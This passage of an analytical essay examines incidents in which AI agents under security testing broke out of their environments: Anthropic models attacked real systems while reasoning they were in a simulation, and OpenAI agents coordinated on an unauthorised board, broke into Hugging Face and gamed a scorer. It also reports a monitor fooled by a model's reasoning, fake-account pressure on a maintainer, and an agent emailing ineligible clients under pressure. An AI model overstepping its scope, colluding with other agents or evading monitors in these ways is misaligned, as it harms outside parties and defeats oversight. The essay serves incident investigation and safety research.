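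The January run shows how a bad deployment plan can undermine a model's good behaviour. When the early Opus 4.6 found that its target was gone, it tried to give up, but the command failed. It tried seven more times over the rest of the run, and between attempts it attacked somebody else's computer. A working exit command would probably have ended the run at the first attempt, though the broken one doesn't excuse the attack. Anthropic then took about seven months to find the intrusion, which was a failure of supervision regardless of what the model had done wrong.

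### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. This argument was reasonable. Anthropic had told the models to attack a target and had said that nothing they could reach was real. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target is not clear evidence that the exercise has ended. The models pursued only the goal they had been given, and the newest one stopped by itself when it realised its target was real.

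The July report still found some fault with the models. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic thought the model went too far regardless of what it believed, and promised more training. But the milder description spread more widely. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw the incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure.

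By 31 August, Anthropic no longer thought that operations alone explained what had happened. The September assessment named two forms of misalignment:

- Biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.
- Recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even though this could cause harm.

Anthropic also criticised its earlier method of drawing strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. This was like an investigator treating a suspect's statement as proof of an honest mistake. Anthropic needed evidence that did not depend on the model's own account.

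### Running the record again with different evidence

Most of that evidence came from a method called resampling. Researchers cut off the stored record of a run at a chosen point, such as just before a harmful decision, and change something in it, for example by adding a sign that a system is real. They then have the same model continue from there many times and compare how often it goes ahead with how often it does so from the unedited record. If a false belief caused the attack, correcting that belief should prevent it.

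An investigator can come close to rerunning an AI agent's decision with corrected information, which courts cannot do with people. The dissenting judges in *McCann* thought that the soldiers would have fired even if they had heard the accurate version of Soldier G's report, but nobody could test this.

Anthropic's results differed sharply between models:

| Model | What the researchers added to the record | How often the model went ahead |
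|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
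| Opus 4.7 | A firm instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the stronger signs raised the share of reruns in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its conduct hardly changed. In one rerun it wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless". It gave up the original route only when the evidence was unambiguous, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the reruns. This looks more like recklessness, in the sense of the *Galić* judgment, than an honest mistake.

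Mythos 5 was also biased toward interpreting the evidence as simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each computer response from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the responses as real for about 1% of its actions and described them as part of a simulation for 72%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original reasoning didn't address the question in the remaining 27% of cases.

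Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise, and its reasoning questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers paused the run and asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, so the false briefing about a simulation cannot explain much of its conduct. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, but when asked who had given it, it conceded every time that it had none. The deployer should have stated in the prompt who, if anyone, had given authorisation, and the model should have checked.

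The reruns also undercut the most encouraging finding in the July report, that the research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so Anthropic may have been lucky. But a small change to the plan made a large difference. When researchers told the model it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

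In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Later results make this less certain for Mythos 5. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Mythos 5's run had nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the very beginning might have had little effect by the end. However, the reminders came when the model was already pursuing its plan, and a limit stated at the start might have kept it from adopting the plan at all.

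These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns start partway through, so the model may be continuing a pattern already in the record. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the computer responses, and AI graders scored most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which seems right.

The researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activity, using tools that translate it into words. In 19% of the actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 had convinced itself that the environment was simulated or continued despite believing it was real. The public evidence on EchoLeak left a similar question open, but investigators in that case had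 much less evidence to examine.

### The same test with different models

Resampling changes the evidence but keeps the same model, so Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the situation and ran different models through it. The copy contained an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for the newer Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1, and 12%, the lowest, for Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

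Every model faced the same kind of test, so the plan cannot explain a gap this large. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour and every model that acted harmfully had first concluded, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in the copy occur in real use.

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and the normal safeguards are on, but another of its experiments makes that a little less reassuring. Researchers gave the models coding and data tasks that were unrelated to security but could not be completed without testing or breaking the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to get past those limits in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Ordinary users sometimes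 set impossible tasks without realising it.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its released models would have blocked all three, because they react to hacking of any kind. That supports the case for judging the plan, since Anthropic had these filters and deliberately left them off.

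More worryingly, one of the monitors that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and the computer's responses, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, though. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning. An investigator needs to review the actions both with and without the reasoning, and should be suspicious when the conclusions differ.

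This also breaks the assumption of independence in the formula for expected harm, because the same reasoning that made Mythos 5 more likely to act harmfully made the monitor less likely to flag it. A company that had tested the monitor only on clumsy or openly malicious behaviour would have greatly underestimated how often it would miss harmful behaviour when the model's reasoning plausibly justified each step. Anthropic says its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

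### How far the Gibraltar comparison goes

The briefing in Anthropic's tests had the same defect as the one in Gibraltar, because the planners presented an assumption as a certainty and did not tell whoever had to act on it how uncertain it was. They could have written in the prompt that they expected the network to be closed and that the model should stop if it found otherwise. In the Cypriot hostage case, the European Court gave the police credit for a similar warning.

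The court in *McCann* excused the soldiers because they had an honest belief based on good reasons. At the start of each test, the models had good reasons too. But the soldiers had a second or two to react to a moving hand, while Mythos 5 worked for hours and kept receiving evidence against what it had been told. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is hardly a normal part of such a test. The excuse weakens the longer an agent has to notice that its briefing is wrong. It hardly applies to Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real.

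The comparison fails in a more important respect. The British authorities trained soldiers who already had characters and consciences of their own, and a criminal court could have tried those soldiers. Anthropic shaped nearly everything that determines how Claude reacts to an inconvenient fact. A finding that Mythos 5 behaved badly is therefore also a finding about Anthropic as its developer.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The other left them out, partly because the company suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation. The company now says it is "reasonably confident"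 that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, and that this probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

A later experiment supports this. Starting from a halfway point in Mythos 5's training, Anthropic trained another version with more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic found no single root cause. One possible contributor is that much of a model's training takes place in simulations, which may teach it to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. If so, Anthropic's training had unintentionally misled the models in the same way its prompt did.

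### Problems outside Irregular's tests

The four incidents all began with a connection that nobody had meant to leave open. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case on 4 August 2026, after tests in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

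In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that the problems appeared in tests of both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic's training cannot be the whole explanation.

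AISI's researchers built their own simulated copy of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

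This rule goes further than Anthropic's cautious treatment of its own replica and seems safer, because a model that cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real world should not rely on the difference. Its drawback is that a model may sometimes be right that nothing is at stake, and its conduct is then weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test.

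AISI's plan was also at fault, because AISI had put a model with weakened safeguards on the live internet and relied on the model to stay within bounds. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default, and now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

Anthropic also found various misconfigurations in its own test environments when it ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. Models had used these misconfigurations, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

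### Would isolation have been enough?

Isolating the test environments as intended would almost certainly have prevented the four incidents, and Anthropic itself believes this. Isolation is also quicker to fix than a model's character, and it works for models that nobody has trained yet. A company can check isolation before each run, whereas Anthropic's tests before release had failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 might behave.

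The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. It argues that a model which uploads malicious software after convincing itself that nothing is real is "behaving exactly as instructed, on a false premise". The reruns count against that reading of Mythos 5, because the model carried on at about the same rate when researchers weakened the premise.

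Isolation also protects much less outside a test, because most agents need access to email, websites and company databases to be useful. A deployer will sometimes set the wrong permissions, give an impossible task or pass on a false assumption. The model's own conduct is then one of the few remaining safeguards against harm. Anthropic accepts this, saying that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

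Which of these matters more depends on what the reviewer is deciding. Someone deciding whether Anthropic may restart its security tests should look first at the network, the prompts and the monitoring. For deciding whether to let thousands of other companies use Mythos 5, the model's conduct over those hours is more useful evidence, because Anthropic will never see those companies' plans. The false briefing makes that conduct less informative, but the reruns show that it still reveals something.

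### When "operational failure" becomes an excuse

A developer has good reasons to prefer blaming an incident on how a test was set up rather than on the model. Fixing a network setting takes days, compared with months for retraining. An outside partner can share the embarrassment. Most of all, this diagnosis protects the product's reputation, because customers have no reason to worry about a model that misbehaved only when it was given false information. If Anthropic had closed its inquiry in July, it could have sealed the network but learned much less about the model's biased reasoning.

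Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against bad faith. It published the July account within a week of finding the incidents, reversed part of it six weeks later, released the Mythos 5 transcript and admitted a training mistake that no outsider could have discovered. In the July report, it also promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This attitude suits an inquiry into prevention, like those in aviation, but taking the blame for the set-up can still draw attention away from the model.

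A company can also make the opposite excuse, citing misalignment, which is an unsolved scientific problem, to make a basic security failure seem unavoidable. In the Tempe crash, the driver took the blame for faults in Uber's system. A careless deployer could similarly shift blame to a model, which would have no legal representation to dispute it.

Outsiders can't easily tell which excuse they are hearing, because the developer holds the transcripts and the unreleased models. The American military's investigation of its own strike on Kunduz had the same weakness. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended, but METR does not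 appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

A separate METR review of one section of an Anthropic risk report appeared in October, but it does not replace the investigation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

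Resampling is a partial remedy because it makes the excuse testable. A developer that blames a false or incomplete briefing should have to rerun the incident with the briefing corrected and let an outsider check the result. Opus 4.7 would do fairly well on this test because it stopped when told it had no permission, but Mythos 5 would not, since strong evidence that it was attacking real systems barely changed its behavior.

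## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security evaluations got past their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents had reached real companies through a connection that nobody knew was open, but one team at OpenAI had seen agents accessing the internet without permission about six weeks before the intrusion.

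OpenAI was both developer and deployer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had invited the three researchers to study how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

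### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI gave most of this timeline in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a security evaluation whose agents were using a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
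| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator rights |
| 7 July | After repairs, security evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
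| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and made a public announcement |

By 5 July, two groups at OpenAI had come across the message board: the team in May and the on-call staff in June. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or realise what it meant that the agents were communicating. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing how this had happened.

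Those leaders treated the outage as a software problem. Their staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, reported the flaw to the software's maker and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. Nobody had dealt with whatever was making the agents attack the service, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out and started a new board. The repair was in effect a test of fixing the isolation without changing the model, and it lasted less than two days, though stronger isolation might have held.

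According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restart, and many ran for days. A small run, with someone reading the results, would have tested the repair at much less risk.

This criticism hardly depends on hindsight in the case of the late-May sighting, because agents that were supposed to be offline were online, which is a failure of isolation whatever happens next. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI's two accounts differ on this. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a fault that the technical report's wording does not.

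The on-call staff in June had a harder decision, because agents in a hacking exercise are supposed to probe systems and stopping a run wastes work. Agents had taken administrator rights the day before, but responders apparently discovered this only on 5 July. At Kunduz, the people who received MSF's calls could not stop the gunship themselves. OpenAI's staff could have recommended stopping the run, but they lacked clear rules about when to do so, which OpenAI has since begun to write.

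OpenAI discovered the intrusion through an alert on 19 July, triggered by an attack on its own internal systems that the agents had continued after Hugging Face locked them out. It did not discover the intrusion by monitoring Hugging Face's systems or its agents' internet traffic. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents hit another company. That is probably right, since the May sighting became public only when OpenAI explained the July intrusion.

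### Tasks with no solution and no way out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. They found that agents with impossible tasks usually began by looking for a way to cheat. That search led them to the shared service and then to other agents.

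OpenAI describes these as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Its models rarely gave up, and it had let some of them reason far more than its public products allow, to measure their full ability. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. Permission to abandon a broken task had worked reliably on Anthropic's research model.

OpenAI had some warning of this too. ExploitGym's creators had said some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI could have counted the ones its models had never solved. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also described a study in which agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions". OpenAI had supplied models and information for that study.

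The fault was in giving the agents impossible tasks, very long runs and a shared service, but no accepted way to report a broken task. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Removing every unsolved task would have been a poor remedy, because a test needs problems that earlier models could not solve to show how much better a new model is.

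### Running with reduced safeguards

The models OpenAI provides to customers come with filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran the July evaluations without these protections.

OpenAI had the same good reason as Anthropic to switch off the filters, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not affect the model's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

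According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. But the agents discussed their plans so openly that a less specialised monitor might also have caught them. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and in June the staff who received one let the run continue.

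OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In the best result OpenAI reported, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Other set-ups may reduce it less. In the formula for expected harm, this lowers the chance of a harmful act per run, and the deployer can do it without retraining the model.

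### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The set-up explains why the agents were tempted to cheat, but their written reasoning shows that many knew they had gone too far. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

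The instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in one target. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and the investigators found none that concluded otherwise. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the check on whether agents understood this covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. They warn that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it reviewed, so their account may be too charitable.

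A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. A deployer could easily provide a reporting channel, which would at least give agents a way to report.

A few agents refused to take part, though they had seen the same message board and were working under the same plan as the others. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." The plan made an attack likely, but these refusals show that the attack was avoidable.

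A false briefing is therefore harder to blame here than in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's agents did hold one important false belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they thought an automatic scorer would read their records and reject those answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

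That mistake explains why the agents broke in but doesn't excuse it. The soldiers in Gibraltar believed something that, if true, would have justified shooting. But breaking into another company to fool the scorer would have been just as unacceptable if the scorer had worked as the agents believed.

The influence of other agents is a somewhat better excuse. One agent paused because it thought it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and one of its researchers suggested that this might explain why agents followed requests posted on the board. If so, decisions OpenAI made before the evaluations began partly explain what the agents did.

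### Training as an earlier decision

Ezell and colleagues classify training choices as system factors. OpenAI found several that probably mattered here. It had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and some training tasks had rewarded cheating.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and earned the reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating became more common during training that contributed to the research model. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose over one of those training runs.

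The research agents that built the new message board in July had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unauthorised internet access were available. By missing the warning in May and leaving both open, OpenAI may have let its models practise the behaviour later seen in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Under HFACS, tolerating a violation is enough to make it routine, and rewarding one, even unintentionally, goes further. As with Mythos 5, a finding that these agents acted badly is also a finding about their developer, specifically about how people at OpenAI had set up the training.

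OpenAI's main defence is that training involves so many tasks that some will be broken. The line between cheating and an efficient shortcut can also be hard to draw. These are fair reasons to expect some mistakes, but OpenAI had studied this kind of cheating for a decade, so it had good reason to check how often its newest models were earning rewards that way. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also cites media reports suggesting that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents.

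The causal link is less certain than the timeline. OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed" to what the research model did, and no outside investigator has tested this. A convincing test would be to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and run the same evaluation on it.

### The company's responsibility and the agents' behaviour

Some critics thought that OpenAI's talk of autonomous agents distracted from its own responsibility. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He said that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release, not marketers. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that explanations focused only on the model are weak because tools, permissions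 and security controls surround it.

The order in which the facts came out supports the critics. The public heard in July that agents had carried out an unprecedented attack, but heard only five weeks later that an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May. An AI company would also be much more comfortable saying that its models are astonishingly capable than saying that it let the run continue.

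Others reply that the behaviour is dangerous whoever is to blame. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

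The failed repair in early July supports this reply. OpenAI's responders closed the known holes, as a critic of its security would have wanted them to do first, and the agents found new ones. But the failure also supports the critics, because people at OpenAI decided to restart without finding out why the agents had attacked. An explanation of the agents' behaviour excuses the company only if the company could not have known about it or changed it.

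### Who gets to investigate

In late July, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents like this one and open the worst ones to root cause investigations that independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes questions about what the agents did and why, including whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also describes questions about how training produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

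The investigation that OpenAI allowed was much narrower:

| Access METR wants | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
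| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned two days but invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

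The investigators' agreement limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But one marked removal covered how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, information that is central to finding a root cause.

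The investigators also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who can work only by invitation will face some version of this problem.

The scope excluded the late-May sighting, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's response to the incident. Outsiders therefore checked how the agents had behaved, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for an account of what its managers knew and decided. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the driver's conduct.

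In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, quoting an employee who had told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while". If that is true, a series of smaller incidents might reveal more about OpenAI's supervision than the one that became public.

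Existing rules may not require such disclosures. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model. In the United States, Common Dreams quoted two experts who said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. OpenAI has put the research model in restricted storage, so an investigator with those powers might still be able to run it.

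## Experiments that change the deployment and keep the model the same

An incident happens once, under one deployment plan, so investigators can only estimate what the same model would have done under a better plan. An experimenter can run one model many times under two plans and count the harms under each. Anthropic reran its own incidents from partway through, but other researchers have run whole tasks from the start.

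### The same agent with and without written limits

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contacts. The agent's job was to email clients their quarterly performance update. It could search the contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails, although no email left the simulation. Only 14 contacts met all three conditions for receiving the update: they were current clients, the firm classed them as professional investors, and they had agreed to marketing. In Hong Kong, using personal data for direct marketing without consent can lead to three years in prison.

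Each time the agent said it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager sent up to six messages, including "Use what's in the system and do what you can". None named an ineligible group or gave permission to drop a condition. If the agent asked how far to widen the audience, the manager told it to use its judgement.

Voroshilov changed only the agent's instructions. One version stated the three conditions in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting, and neither version mentioned the law.

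| | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent assembled a list with ineligible people on it | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs in which it emailed ineligible people | 4 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| People emailed in a run | 14 or 31 | 0 to 220 |

The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the runs with stated limits, but that figure comes from a milder condition in which the manager sent only three messages. The like-for-like comparison is 4 against 13. If the extra sentence had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about once in 400 repetitions. The abstract also reports that 94% of the 220 people emailed in the worst run had no demonstrable consent, but according to the appendix, 131 (60%) lacked consent and 206 (94%) were ineligible for some reason.

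One sentence in the plan made a large difference, but the agent still bears some responsibility. The database had a field for marketing consent, and in a run with stated limits, the same model cited privacy law that nobody had shown it. The model therefore had enough information to treat consent as important, and a careful employee given the same vague instructions would probably have checked.

### The list and the emails

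In all 30 runs, the agent made at least one search that left out a condition. When the limits were stated, these searches returned up to 213 ineligible people. A reviewer who started from the harm would look at the 17 runs in which the agent emailed someone it shouldn't have. They would see no problem in the other 13, even though the agent had the names of ineligible people in those runs too and only had to decide to email one of them to cause a breach.

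The 17 breaches would be easy to miss too. Each email was accurate and well written, and the only fault was who received it. Hong Kong's securities regulator requires a person to review the output of AI language models in high-risk uses, but someone checking these emails one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the agent's searches.

It seems fairer to treat a wide search as a near miss than as misconduct. An agent under pressure to explain a small number might reasonably look at who else is in the database, and in 11 of the 15 runs with stated limits it looked and then held back. Voroshilov leaves open whether pulling up the records for a marketing list is itself unlawful. A deployer would still want to know about the search, even if nobody deserves blame for it.

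*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two small, older models and found a similar gap between attempted and completed harms. In one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases but succeeded in only 41%.

### Which controls worked

Voroshilov then added four controls to the set-up with vague instructions:

- **Purpose:** the agent sees a statement of its authorised task at every turn.
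- **Permission:** the search tool refuses any query outside the three conditions.
- **Proof:** a log compares what the agent was allowed to do with what it did.
- **Persistence:** a check just before each email goes out blocks ineligible recipients.

With all four in place, the agent never assembled an unlawful list or sent an unlawful email in 15 runs. In 13 of them it reached exactly the 14 eligible clients.

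Voroshilov then ran an ablation, removing some of the controls to see which ones mattered. The paper concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, but it tested only two partial sets of controls. Without the restricted search, the agent widened its list in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email anyone ineligible, so the final check had nothing to block. With only the log and the final check, the agent widened its list in every run and tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, but the check blocked every attempt.

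This is good evidence that the final check was enough in this setting, since the log changed no outcome. Nobody tested the stated purpose or the restricted search alone. The main experiment did include a stated purpose without the other controls, but the agent saw it once, at the start, and still breached in 4 of 15 runs. Repeating it at every turn may have helped, but the difference could also be luck.

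In the formula for expected harm, the final check cuts the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds but leaves the chance of an attempt high. The drawback is that runs relying on it took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls, and in two of those runs the agent emailed nobody. Fifteen clean runs are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%. That is less worrying for the final check, which applies a fixed rule, than for a written purpose the model has to follow.

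### One firm and mostly one model

According to the paper's subtitle, deployment practice, "not model capability", determines whether agents comply. The experiment cannot show this, because nearly every run used the same model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. A replication with OpenAI's GPT-4o had only two runs, both with the vague instructions and cut off after 40 steps. In each, the agent listed 227 people, 213 of them ineligible, and in one it had emailed 28 ineligible people by the cut-off. GPT-4o can therefore fail in the same way, but none of its runs stated the limits, so nobody knows whether the extra sentence would help it as much. By September 2026, neither was a leading model.

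Voroshilov also never tested the vague instructions without the manager's pressure. When the instructions stated the limits and there was no pressure, the agent made no such breach in ten runs. The 13 breaches may have depended on both the missing sentence and the manager's pressure, and a deployer could have changed either.

The firm's records also affected which rule the agent broke. In the main database, the agent dropped the investor condition, which raised the number of available contacts from 14 to 94. Dropping consent would have raised it to 140. In another version of the database, dropping the investor condition would have added only 11 people and dropping consent 132, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov concludes that regulatory weight played no part in the choice. The first result suggests it may have, since the agent kept the consent condition when dropping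 it would have added more people. Either way, two firms with different records could give the same model the same instructions and end up breaking different rules.

Voroshilov calls the study an existence proof, not an estimate of how often this happens in real firms. The firm in the study is invented. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice in Hong Kong. The code and logs are public, so others can check the scoring.

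### Teams made of the same model

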